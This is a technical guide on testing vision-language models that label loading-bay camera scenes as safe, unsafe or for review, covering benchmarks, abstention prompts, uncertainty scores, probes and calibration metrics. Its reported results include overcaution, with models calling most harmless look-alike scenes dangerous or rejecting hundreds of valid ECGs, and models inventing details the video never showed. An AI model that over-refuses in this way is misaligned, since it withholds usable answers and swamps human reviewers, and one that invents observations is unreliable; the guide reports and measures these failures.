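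The choice of what to remove matters as much as the quality of the edit. Erasing the worker from behind the pallets leaves an empty bay, which is a clear scene with the label SAFE. To make the scene ambiguous, the edit has to hide the worker but leave the strip of cloth visible, so that both readings remain possible. On a real site, staging may be easier than editing. Someone can photograph a volunteer and then a vest on a hook, each with and without pallets in the way, without editing any of the pictures.

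Some paired sets contain no ambiguous scenes. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) introduced VERI, a set of 100 pairs of synthetic images. One image in each pair shows an emergency, such as a person who needs resuscitation, and the other shows a safe look-alike, such as a class practising on a mannequin. The team altered the images until three evaluators agreed that the emergency clearly needed help and the look-alike was plainly harmless, which took more than five rounds per pair on average.

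The team asked 17 VLMs whether each scene was dangerous or safe. The models recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies but also called 31% to 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. All 17 got the same seven safe scenes wrong. Typical errors involved storm footage on a drive-in cinema screen and ketchup that looked like blood. Four of the models showed the same pattern on 25 pairs of real photographs. Telling models to answer "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk reduced false alarms but increased missed emergencies.

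VERI is a good source of clear scenes that look doubtful, which any test of needless reviews should include. It can't measure review recall, because its builders removed every scene on which a REVIEW would have been right. It also doesn't establish that VLMs are generally too cautious. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), three models judged 60 other pairs of safe and unsafe images. Two of them missed unsafe images much more often than they flagged safe ones (24 against 8, and 39 against 8), while the third flagged safe images more often than it missed unsafe ones. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the images, so an operator has to include both clearly safe and clearly unsafe scenes.

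### Experts applying a written rule

Annotators can assume a missing fact without saying so, as with the mechanic's permit, so their votes on a picture may not show that a rule leaves the case open. Experts who know the rule can say directly whether it applies.

*RuleSafe-VL* draws on the public moderation policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. Experts broke the policies into 93 atomic rules, each the smallest condition a reviewer can check, and identified 92 relations between them, such as an exception that overrides a ban. The benchmark has 2,166 cases about nudity, dangerous behaviour or graphic injury, each pairing an image with text. Experts marked 918 cases decidable and 1,248 underdetermined, meaning that a missing fact about audience or purpose could change the outcome.

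Ten models had to tell the two kinds apart using the policy, the image and the text. The benchmark scores them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. Each F1 score combines recall (the share of cases with that answer that the model finds) and precision (how often the model is correct when it gives that answer). On an evenly split set, guessing at random scores about 50 and giving the same answer every time scores 33. The best model scored 64.5. Two human experts averaged 88.9 on a sample of 450 cases.

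If we treat "underdetermined" as REVIEW, the results also give each model's review recall and needless review rate. Each range below covers the three policy areas.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Review recall | Needless review rate | Macro-F1 with rules listed | Macro-F1 with guided reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 72–82% | 38–61% | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.1 | 88–94% | 53–83% | 65.5 | 60.1 |
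| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.6 | 33–54% | 21–24% | 61.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.7 | 14–34% | 17–22% | 47.8 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.6 | 4–13% | 8–10% | 39.7 | 40.7 |

The three large commercial models mostly decided cases they should have left open, while the small open models mostly abstained on cases they should have decided. Even the best-performing model would have sent between 38% and 61% of the decidable cases to a person. These models are from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

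The last two columns come from an experiment on whether the prompt was at fault. The ordinary prompt already contained the policy text. Adding the atomic rules and their relations raised the scores of eight of nine models by at most 5.5 points and lowered GPT-5.4's score. Asking the models to work through the conditions and how they interact changed scores by between −4.4 and +2.2 points. The models evidently have trouble judging whether evidence is sufficient even when the prompt includes the rules.

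GPT-5.4 scored 68.0 when it saw only the text of each case and 51.7 when it also saw the image, which should worry anyone building an image test. The experts judged separately whether the text alone was sufficient, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable, but the wording can clearly provide much of the information a model uses.

Experts removed 86 disputed cases because no reading of the evidence and the policy was defensible. Some needed facts the benchmark couldn't supply, and in others the policy had incompatible readings. Removing them makes the answer key cleaner, but it limits "underdetermined" to cases where experts can agree that something specific is missing. A live system will also meet cases that experts can't resolve, and a REVIEW label is arguably most useful for those. The removal probably has little effect on scores, since even getting all 86 wrong would have lowered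 a model's accuracy over the enlarged set by less than four percentage points. The larger limitation is that the benchmark can't show how a model behaves on these unresolved cases.

Expert judgement of this kind is also little help with the orange cloth, where the rule is clear and the doubt is about what the picture shows.

### Agreement among models

Models are much cheaper than experts, so test-set builders often use them to choose which cases experts should review. For *RuleSafe-VL*, two models each labelled every case twice. Cases where the four judgements differed went to an expert, and experts audited a random 300 of the rest. HumblePRM also uses a panel of models.

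Disagreement among models is a reasonable reason to inspect a scene, but a poor way to decide whether it is ambiguous. Luo and colleagues tested nine VLMs released in 2026 on 452 edited photographs. All nine were wrong on 73 images, reporting that a removed part was still visible. All nine were right on 72, and they split on the other 307. Individual human answers to the same images were correct 98% of the time. A builder who labeled the images by whether the models agreed would therefore have accepted 73 wrong labels as certain and marked two-thirds of a set of clear images as ambiguous.

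Liu and colleagues use two models to label the training data for CARA. Their images come from films, so they could collect descriptions of what happens just before and after each one. They train one model with these descriptions as context and another without them. If the model with context gets a question right with confidence above 0.7, and the model without it gets the question wrong with confidence below 0.5, they label the question as lacking context. If both are right with confidence above 0.7, they label the context sufficient. They discard the remaining questions. CARA then learns to predict these labels from the image and question alone.

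CARA was tested on 500 human-checked questions of each kind from each of two benchmarks. It was right on about 76% and 73% of them when trained on the same benchmark, but on 65% and 54% when trained on the other one. Abstaining on low confidence was right about half the time, no better than chance. This is surprising because low confidence was one of the criteria for picking the candidate questions. A badly placed threshold might explain it.

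The idea behind CARA transfers well to a fixed camera. If the frames from the next thirty seconds change the answer, the first frame probably didn't contain enough evidence. However, this check misses scenes that stay ambiguous, such as a vest hanging on its hook all day.

### The majority label or the whole distribution

Builders usually score the model's confidence against the majority label from the panel's vote. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this is wrong in principle when people really disagree.

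Suppose 70% of people label each of 100 scenes UNSAFE and 30% disagree, and a model answers UNSAFE with 70% confidence every time. If the majority label counts as correct, the model is right on all 100 scenes and looks badly underconfident. To look calibrated, it would have to report 100% confidence, which would hide the scenes' ambiguity.

Baan and colleagues showed that measuring calibration against the majority label can penalize a predictor that matches the human votes exactly. They used ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human votes each, and built an ideal predictor that output the vote shares. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured against the majority label, was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. A standard correction cut the ordinary model's gap to 0.03 but barely brought its probabilities closer to the human votes. They propose comparing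 the model's probabilities with the vote shares item by item. If people split 70 to 30 and the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2.

Tao and colleagues accept the criticism but keep the usual measure and change the label. They score each answer against the vote of one randomly chosen annotator and average over 100 draws. The model that writes 70% is then right 70% of the time, as it should be. In a constructed example, correcting a model against majority labels reduced its calibration error on those labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but increased its calibration error against random annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. They also found that one random vote per item, which is much cheaper to collect than votes from a full panel, was enough to fit a good correction.

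Their measure is still an average over many scenes, so a model that outputs 70% every time can pass even if half the scenes split people 90 to 10 and the other half 50 to 50. The item-by-item comparison detects this, but it needs enough votes on each item to estimate the split.

Annotator votes can also mislead when a true answer exists but annotators are bad at finding it. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that majority voting may not remove a bias the annotators share, and that adjusting a model towards their agreement can make it worse calibrated to the truth. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the condition for treating votes as probabilities. For example, among questions where 60% of votes go to one option, that option must be correct 60% of the time. A builder has to check that this holds.

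The loading bay example needs both kinds of target, inspection results and annotator votes. Someone can check whether a worker is behind the pallets. Suppose 70% of annotators call cloth scenes like this one unsafe, but inspections find a worker in only 20% of them. The review calculation should use the 20%. With the fallible supervisor described earlier, a 20% chance of danger calls for REVIEW, while a 70% chance calls for UNSAFE, so a model calibrated to the votes would stop work too often. The votes are still the right evidence that the image is ambiguous. They are also the only available target for the lorry driver who may or may not count as a pedestrian, because inspection can't settle that question until someone clarifies the rule.

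### A procedure

1. **Collect scenes from several sources.** Start with a random sample from the camera's own log, which shows how common ambiguous scenes are. Add scenes on which models disagree, scenes where staff called the supervisor, staged pairs, and clear look-alikes such as a mannequin or an empty vest. If any images are edited, edit some clear ones in the same way so that the editing doesn't give away the label.

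2. **Have ten people label each scene independently.** They should see the same still image as the model, without its answer. Count the scene as ambiguous if at least two dissent, and ask the dissenters what would settle it. Someone who knows the site rule should separately mark cases that the rule leaves open. Keep the scenes on which the experts can't agree in a group of their own, and don't delete them.

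3. **Record what was really there.** Wherever possible, send someone to look at the time, because nobody can inspect the pallets a month later.

4. **Include more ambiguous scenes than the camera would normally record.** If 2% of scenes are ambiguous, a random thousand contains about 20, and a measured review recall of 80% could easily be off by 18 points. With 200 ambiguous scenes the margin is about 6 points. Between a quarter and a half of the test set is a workable share, but the operator must then convert the results back to the natural mix. A system with 90% review recall and a 5% needless review rate sends 47.5% of an evenly split test set to the supervisor, but only 6.7% of scenes in a bay where 2% are ambiguous.

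5. **Split the scenes into a set for tuning and a set for testing before anyone tries a prompt.** Use the first to choose prompts and thresholds, and the second only for the final measurement. Keep both halves of a pair, and all frames of one event, on the same side of the split. The 452 pairs in *MissingBench-Verified*, for example, come from only 175 photographs, so a random split would put near-copies of the tuning images into the test.

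## Getting an uncertainty signal from the model

The threshold design needs a score that is low for the orange cloth and high for the empty bay. The operator's choice of scores depends mainly on their access to the model. A customer of a commercial model may see only the text of its replies, while someone who runs an open model can read every number it computes.

| Signal | What the operator needs | Extra cost per image |
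|---|---|---|
| Abstain option in the prompt | The model's reply | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | The model's reply | A few more words of output |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | None |
| Agreement across repeated samples | Many replies to the same image | One full reply per sample |
| Trained selector | Image and label embeddings, plus labelled examples | A small second network |
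| Memory-augmented selection | The reply, a second model and a library of images | A small second model and a search |
| Probe | The model's internal activations, plus labelled examples | Almost none |

Most of these signals predict whether the model's answer is wrong, which is different from whether the scene is ambiguous.

### An abstain option in the prompt

The easiest way to get an uncertainty signal is to tell the model in the prompt that it may answer "unknown". Wang and Nalisnick took 1,000 photographs, damaged them with noise, blur and other corruptions, and asked several VLMs to sort them into ten everyday categories. Accuracy fell as the damage increased. When the prompt allowed "unknown", the models rejected more images as the damage increased, and they were much more accurate on the images they still classified. Some of the larger models declined to classify the most damaged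 images even when the prompt didn't offer that option.

The same sentence, which allows the models to answer "unknown", improved accuracy only slightly on 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo, a collection of telescope images that volunteers have sorted by shape. The models were less accurate on galaxies whose shape the volunteers disagreed about, but their answers were no less consistent on these galaxies when Wang and Nalisnick sampled several per image. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models know too little about galaxies to notice what is ambiguous about them. They didn't test a model with that knowledge, but the explanation is plausible, and models could have the same problem with a loading bay that has unusual equipment.

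An abstain option can also cause far too many rejections. In another test, the models had to label electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity) as normal or abnormal and return "unknown" for anything else. The set contained 1,000 real ECGs and 500 random line patterns. GPT-4o-mini rejected every pattern, a recall of 1.000, but its precision was 0.360. Only 36% of its rejections were patterns, so it must also have rejected about 889 of the 1,000 real ECGs. The prompt also allowed "unknown" for a trace that the model couldn't classify, so some of these rejections may have been reasonable for a model that can't read ECGs, but they would still have overwhelmed a reviewer.

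A larger model wasn't reliably better. By the same arithmetic, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rejected about 50 real ECGs and the 72-billion-parameter version about 756. The journal version of the study, *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026), draws the same conclusions about ordinary photographs and specialist images.

Other models rarely choose to abstain. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 16 frames from an episode of a television comedy and asked in what order a named character changed outfits. The models answered 23% to 38% of 129 such questions correctly. The five options already included "I don't know", which the models chose on 2% to 9% of questions. When the researchers added a sixth option, "I cannot determine this from the video", the models chose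 it on 0%, 3.1% and 11.6% of questions. Qwen2.5-VL, which used it most, was right on only about 43% of the questions it answered.

These questions had right answers, so the test shows whether models recognise their own limits but provides little evidence about ambiguous scenes. It also suggests that the form of the abstain option matters. When Qwen2.5-VL had to describe the outfits in its own words, 31% of its failures were explicit refusals, but it rarely chose the lettered option for refusing.

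### Permission to abstain in physics videos

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 matched pairs of test items built with a physics simulator. Each item is a short video with a question. One item in each pair has an answer, and the other changes one thing so that it doesn't. In 202 pairs, the change hides the outcome, for example inside a tunnel that two balls are racing through. In 500, the video stops before a chaotic event, such as a die tumbling down steps, has finished. The other 702 pairs keep the video but replace the question with one that has no answer, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

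They tested 16 models with a prompt that didn't mention abstaining, then added an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. A panel of three language models judged whether each reply was an abstention. The table shows results for seven of the models, each averaged over the four kinds of pair.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable items: no instruction | With instruction | Abstained on answerable items: no instruction | With instruction |
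|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct (235B) | 38% | 66% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

The instruction made a large difference to most of the bigger models and had little downside. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on answerable items stayed at 72%. The instruction also made Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, abstain on a quarter of the answerable items.

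The figures without the instruction may be low partly because the prompt described the model as part of a robot and asked for a final answer. A best guess is a reasonable response to that request. An operator who wants abstentions should ask for them explicitly.

The instruction worked best when the image showed that something was hidden. In scenes where a visible object blocked the view, average abstention rose from 27% to 68%. It rose from 5% to 35% in the other scenes from the hidden-outcome set, and only from 0% to 4% on questions about whether a block would slide off a surface. The orange cloth is probably one of the easier cases because the pallets are in plain view. A worker standing just outside the frame would be harder.

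The reply format also affected the results. Pramono and colleagues tried a prompt that required a structured record with a reason and a final answer but didn't mention abstaining. They describe this format as a weak but consistent cue to abstain, although their figures are mixed. Abstention on the chaotic videos rose from 43% to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while abstention on hidden outcomes fell from 19% to 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An operator who develops a prompt using free-text replies should therefore retest it in the format the system will use.

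Models abstained more often on impossible questions than on videos that stopped too early to show the answer. Qwen3-VL Instruct abstained on 82% of the impossible questions about chaotic scenes, but on only 12% of the videos that stopped too early. It rejected a question about the weight of a colour because colours have no weight. But when a video ended before a ball had settled, it answered that the ball would tip the plank to the right instead of abstaining.

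Pramono and colleagues put the typical gap at about four to one. Their most extreme ratio, 197 to 1 for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, comes from an earlier evaluation in which that model abstained on 0.1% of the shortened videos. In the main results it abstained on 6.1%, which would make the ratio about 2.4 to 1. The comparison is also between absurd questions and videos in which the missing information is subtle. For the hidden-outcome scenes, the impossible questions were about details nobody could observe, and the gap was much smaller. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 41% of those questions and 44% of the matching videos. Whether a model abstains may depend more on how obvious the missing information is than on whether it is missing from the text or the picture. In either case, a model that rejects nonsense questions may still overlook a hidden worker.

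Reasoning before answering had mixed effects on abstention. Without the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of unanswerable items with reasoning on and 34% with it off. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained less than the ordinary version without the instruction (29% against 38%) but more with it (74% against 66%). When reasoning models answered an unanswerable question, 17% to 24% of the reasoning texts contained doubts that the final answer left out. A program could search for such doubts and send those scenes to REVIEW, but it would miss most of the failures.

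### Stated confidence

An abstain option is binary, so an operator can't adjust it with a threshold. Asking the model to write a confidence score with its answer provides a number that can be thresholded, and this works with any model that returns text.

The prompt should ask directly for the chance of danger, since that is the number the operator will use. With the costs set out earlier, REVIEW begins at a 2% chance of danger, or 98% confidence in SAFE. A model that gives its confidence in SAFE only in multiples of five can't express that threshold. Asking for the chance of danger makes the prompt clearer, but it doesn't guarantee finer or more accurate numbers.

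If the model writes the label before the confidence in its reply, a low confidence can't change the label.

### Token probabilities over the labels

When the provider returns token probabilities, the operator can get a score from the same single reply. After rescaling the probabilities of the permitted labels to add up to one, a program can summarise them in three common ways:

- **Maximum:** the probability of the top label.
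- **Margin:** the top probability minus the second.
- **Entropy:** −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when the labels share it equally.

Maximum probability, margin and entropy can rank scenes differently when there are three labels. Suppose one scene gets 50% SAFE, 50% UNSAFE and 0% REVIEW, and another gets 50%, 25% and 25%. The maximum is the same for both. The margin between the top two labels is zero for the first scene and 25 points for the second, so the first looks more uncertain. Entropy gives the opposite ranking, with 1 bit for the first and 1.5 bits for the second. With only SAFE and UNSAFE, all three measures rank scenes in the same order, so the operator can use any of them.

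None of the three shows which label is most probable, and SAFE and UNSAFE need different thresholds when one kind of error is worse than the other. The operator should therefore set thresholds on the probability of UNSAFE itself. In the three-label design, a program can also call the supervisor whenever the probability of REVIEW passes a chosen level, even if another label is more probable. This allows finer control than rewording the prompt.

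The simplest summary, the maximum probability, is a reasonable starting point. In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues compared several scores for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the text label closest to it. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Across 13 image datasets, the maximum probability averaged 0.818 and entropy averaged 0.802.

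Token probabilities can mislead in three ways. Rescaling hides cases where the model put most of its probability outside the permitted labels. Models can also favour a particular letter. In the outfit study, Al-Ratrout and colleagues found that InternVL2 answered E on 42% of questions, although E was right on only 24%. An operator can check for this by changing which letter stands for which label, then averaging the results. Finally, if the model writes its reasoning before the letter, the letter's probability depends on that reasoning. A paragraph that concludes "the bay is empty" leaves little probability for UNSAFE, even if the model could easily have written a different one.

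### Agreement across repeated samples

Another way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask the same question several times with random sampling turned on and measure how often the answers agree. If 17 of 20 replies are SAFE, the agreement is 85%. This method needs only the text of the replies, but it takes 20 model calls instead of one.

If the model answers with a single letter and the sampling settings leave its probabilities unchanged, repeated sampling only gives a noisy estimate of the token probabilities. Sampling is more useful when the provider hides those probabilities. It is also more useful when the model reasons before answering, because each sample can take a different line of reasoning.

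Twenty samples are still too few for the loading bay's lower threshold. If a model answers UNSAFE 2% of the time, there is a 67% chance that none of 20 replies will be UNSAFE. It would take about 150 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Agreement between replies also fails to signal uncertainty when the model makes the same mistake every time. If it hasn't learned what a loose hook means, it may answer SAFE in all 20 replies.

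Longer answers need a different comparison, because "a vest on a hook" and "a hanging vest" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning and calculates entropy over the groups. Wang and Nalisnick propose a related score that doesn't depend on the question. The model writes 20 captions for the same image, and a separate language model turns each caption into a vector. Caption diversity is

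D = 1 − the average cosine similarity over all pairs of captions,

where cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Diversity rose as they damaged the photographs more, and it was higher for images that the models rejected than for images they classified. It stayed flat on Galaxy Zoo, even for galaxies that divided the volunteers.

This gives an operator a check to run before collecting any labels. If captions of doubtful loading-bay images vary no more than captions of an empty bay, an "unknown" option is unlikely to work well there. Caption diversity can mislead as a score for individual scenes. Captions of a busy but clearly safe bay may differ because each mentions different boxes, while captions of the cloth scene may all leave out the cloth.

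FUSE, the method that Zhang and Carlone developed, combines the variety of the model's answers with a measure of ambiguity in the input. It works in three steps:

1. Encoders from CLIP turn the image and the question into vectors. A trained add-on turns each vector into a distribution, and a wide distribution suggests an ambiguous input. The widths give a first estimate of uncertainty, m₀, with variance σ₀².
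2. The VLM answers the question n times, with n = 50 in the experiments. FUSE takes an internal vector from the end of each answer and calculates V, the logarithm of the squared volume that the vectors span. Similar answers span a small volume. Answers to which the model gave a low probability count for more.
3. A Bayesian update combines the two estimates:

m = [m₀/σ₀² + n(V − a)/τ²] / [1/σ₀² + n²/τ²].

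Here, a and τ² are the offset and variance of V that the theory predicts. The formula is a weighted average of m₀ and the estimate from the answers alone, (V − a)/n. The final score adds a multiple of the remaining standard deviation.

Zhang and Carlone tested FUSE with one model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, on three sets of questions about images. UMPIRE, in the second row, is an earlier method that uses the variety and probabilities of the answers but not the ambiguity of the input.

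| AUROC for predicting errors | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |
| UMPIRE | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 |
| Token probabilities, adjusted for answer length | 0.763 | 0.698 | 0.639 |

FUSE scores highest on every set, but it beats UMPIRE by only about 0.01 to 0.02. One possible reason is that n² is 2,500 when n is 50, so the answers will outweigh the input estimate unless that estimate has a very small variance. FUSE also takes a lot of computation, since a camera that sends six images a minute would need 300 answers a minute. The operator would also need access to the model's internal vectors and token probabilities. The questions have answer keys, so the results show how well FUSE predicts errors, but not how well it detects ambiguous scenes.

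### Trained selectors and image libraries

An operator with a record of the model's past mistakes can train a second, smaller model to predict new ones. ViLU does this for CLIP. Its input combines the vector for the image, the vector for the label that CLIP chose, and a mixture of the vectors for all possible labels, weighted according to the image. A small network uses this input to estimate the probability that the chosen label is wrong. Including the other labels helps because an image of a container ship is harder to classify when "ocean liner" is also on the list.

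Lafon and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.932 for ViLU, compared with 0.818 for the maximum probability. At a true-positive rate of 95%, ViLU's false-positive rate averaged 30%, compared with 71% for the maximum probability. However, they trained a separate selector on each set of images to get these figures. When they trained ViLU on a large general collection and applied it to 12 other sets, its false-positive rate averaged 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for the maximum probability. They write that ViLU was better on all 12 sets, but their figures show that it was worse on four. Most of its advantage evidently comes from training on images like those in the test.

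ViLU also needs a fixed way to compare images with labels. CLIP provides one, but an operator whose VLM writes free text would have to adapt the method. If the selector is trained on a record of the VLM's mistakes, a lucky guess about the cloth counts as a success, and the selector learns to accept similar guesses. An operator who wants REVIEW on ambiguous scenes should instead train the selector on the "ambiguous" and "clear" labels from the test-building procedure, using scenes kept out of the test.

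Sarkar and colleagues avoid training by using a library of images with captions. For each new image, a separate CLIP-style model finds the most similar images in the library and averages the vectors of their captions, as a substitute for a correct description. The method then measures how close the VLM's answer is to this average, compared with the other possible answers. Because it needs only the VLM's answer, it works with a commercial model that returns nothing else.

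The result depends heavily on the library's contents. Sarkar and colleagues measured the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages risk over different levels of coverage, so lower is better. On photographs of pets, the separate model scored 0.169 without a library, 0.114 with a general library of about 15 million images, and 0.076 with a library of pet photographs. With a library of flowers it scored 0.228, worse than with no library.

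A loading bay could build a suitable library from old images and inspection results. If half the scenes most similar to the orange cloth had a worker behind the pallets and half had an empty vest, the average would fall between the two descriptions and neither SAFE nor UNSAFE would get a high score, which is what the operator wants. The method can fail on a scene unlike anything in the library, because its nearest neighbours may be irrelevant but all support the same answer.

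### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its reply. To build one, an operator runs labelled scenes through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple rule that separates ambiguous scenes from clear ones. The probe can then compute an uncertainty score for a new scene with almost no extra computation, but the operator needs access to the model's activations, which commercial providers rarely allow.

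Pramono and colleagues trained probes on one kind of video pair from TRAPSBench and tested them on another. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC across 12 such combinations ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. When they repeated the test using only unanswerable items that the model had answered anyway, along with their matched pairs, the range was 0.51 to 0.88. The probes were therefore doing more than predicting when the model would abstain. From this and other evidence, they conclude that "the bottleneck is expression, not perception," meaning that the models detect that evidence is missing but don't report it.

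A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information that can separate the two kinds of scene, and the original pixels contain such information too. When Pramono and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of pair, the AUROC was 1.0 from the first layer onward. They attribute this to visible differences between the videos, such as the presence of a wall, and base their argument on the tests across different kinds of pair. Those tests are better evidence, but 0.91 is the best of the 12 results, and they chose the best layer for each combination using the labels of the test items. An operator who had to choose the layer in advance would probably get a lower figure.

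A probe also can't show that the model uses the information, or that the pattern it finds represents missing evidence rather than something broader, such as an unusual input. Pramono and colleagues changed how often models abstained by altering the activations directly, which makes a meaningless correlation less likely, but they leave open whether the models' ordinary abstentions depend on the same pattern.

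The models' behaviour only partly supports the claim. One added instruction raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate on hidden outcomes from 19% to 84%, so the model could clearly detect most of them. Qwen3-VL-8B, the main model in the probing experiments, stayed at 11% on the same items. Either something prevents that model from using what the probe detects, or the probe detects something else.

Some failures look more like problems of perception. On the answerable videos of tumbling dice, the models named the right colour only 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing among six colours. In samples of wrong answers to unanswerable items, 87% to 99% described something that the video didn't show. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the times at which an object entered, hit a wall and rebounded, although the object's motion was completely hidden. Such inventions don't show whether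 the model detected that the information was missing. The Galaxy Zoo results are even harder to explain as a failure of expression, because neither the models' captions nor their repeated answers showed any sign of the ambiguity.

An operator can test this by adding the instruction and comparing the results. If abstention on ambiguous scenes rises sharply and the needless review rate stays low, the model could already detect the ambiguity but didn't report it without the instruction. If little changes, more rewording may not help much. A probe is then worth trying on an open model, but it could easily learn to detect pallets instead of ambiguity, so the training and test sets should include clear scenes with pallets.

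### Results from older models

Most of these figures come from older models. The newest models in Wang and Nalisnick's experiments date from February 2025. Al-Ratrout and colleagues gave the abstention test only to open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 61% of the original questions right, but without the extra option. FUSE and ViLU were built around LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP, which are older still. TRAPSBench includes Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5, but these are also behind the strongest models of late 2026.

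Newer models may well do better, but not always. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on fewer unanswerable items than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash without an instruction, and on slightly more with one. A model's name is also an unreliable guide because the provider can change the model behind it, and Pramono and colleagues couldn't rule out such changes during their evaluation. The comparison between signals is therefore worth repeating on the site's own tuning scenes with the model the site will run, and again whenever the provider replaces that model.

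## Measuring whether stated confidence matches the error rate

Whichever signal an operator picks, someone has to compare it with what was in the scenes. In a hypothetical test, the loading-bay model labels 1,000 images SAFE or UNSAFE and states a confidence for each label, using only three different values. An inspector then records which labels were right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | 95% interval for the share right |
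|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 90% | 87.3% to 92.2% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 225 | 75% | 69.8% to 79.6% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50.2% to 69.1% |

Overall, 82.5% of the labels are right, while the average confidence is 87%. The model is overconfident by 4.5 percentage points.

### The reliability diagram and ECE

A reliability diagram plots these results with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. If confidence is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.95 and 0.80 lie 5 percentage points below it, so the system is overconfident at those levels, and the point for 0.60 lies on it. A score such as a token probability can take a different value for every image, so analysts first group the answers into ranges of confidence, called bins, and plot one point per bin.

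Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

For the table, ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.045. ECE does not show the direction of each gap, so *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also reports the signed difference, confidence minus accuracy. The direction matters in the loading bay because overconfidence lets wrong labels through, while underconfidence wastes the supervisor's time.

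### Brier score and log score

The Brier score counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, then averages the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. A label given at 0.95 scores 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The average over the table is 0.1365.

Honest confidence gives the best expected Brier score. If a label has a true probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected score is

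q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the total is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

The log score is also strictly proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcome. A label with stated confidence 0.95 scores 0.05 if it is right and 3.00 if it is wrong, and the average over the table is 0.446.

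The Brier score and the log score differ most on confident mistakes. If the model states a confidence of 0.999 in a wrong label instead of 0.95, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.90 to 1.00, but the log penalty rises from 3.0 to 6.9. At a stated confidence of 1, the log penalty is infinite, so a single wrong label makes the average infinite too. An operator can cap the stated values at a number such as 0.999, but the average log penalty then depends on the cap.

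### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. A standard decomposition, due to Murphy, separates them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- **Reliability** is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better despite the name. Here it is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.05² = 0.00225.
- **Resolution** measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall 82.5%. Here it is 0.6 × 0.075² + 0.3 × 0.075² + 0.1 × 0.225² = 0.010125.
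- **Uncertainty** depends only on the overall accuracy. Here it is 0.825 × 0.175 = 0.144375.

These combine to 0.1365. Half of the resolution comes from the 100 labels with a stated confidence of 0.60, which a REVIEW threshold would catch first.

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a right label has higher confidence than a wrong one. The table contains 825 right labels and 175 wrong ones, which make 144,375 pairs. The right label has higher confidence in 71,100 pairs, and the two tie in 51,675. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.67. Ties are common because confidence takes only three values.

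Suppose another model gets the same 825 labels right but assigns every label a confidence of 0.825. The table compares it with the original model and with a corrected version of the original that replaces 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.80 with 0.75.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.045 | 0.1365 | 0.446 | 0.67 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.134 | 0.431 | 0.67 |
| 0.825 every time | 0 | 0.144 | 0.464 | 0.50 |

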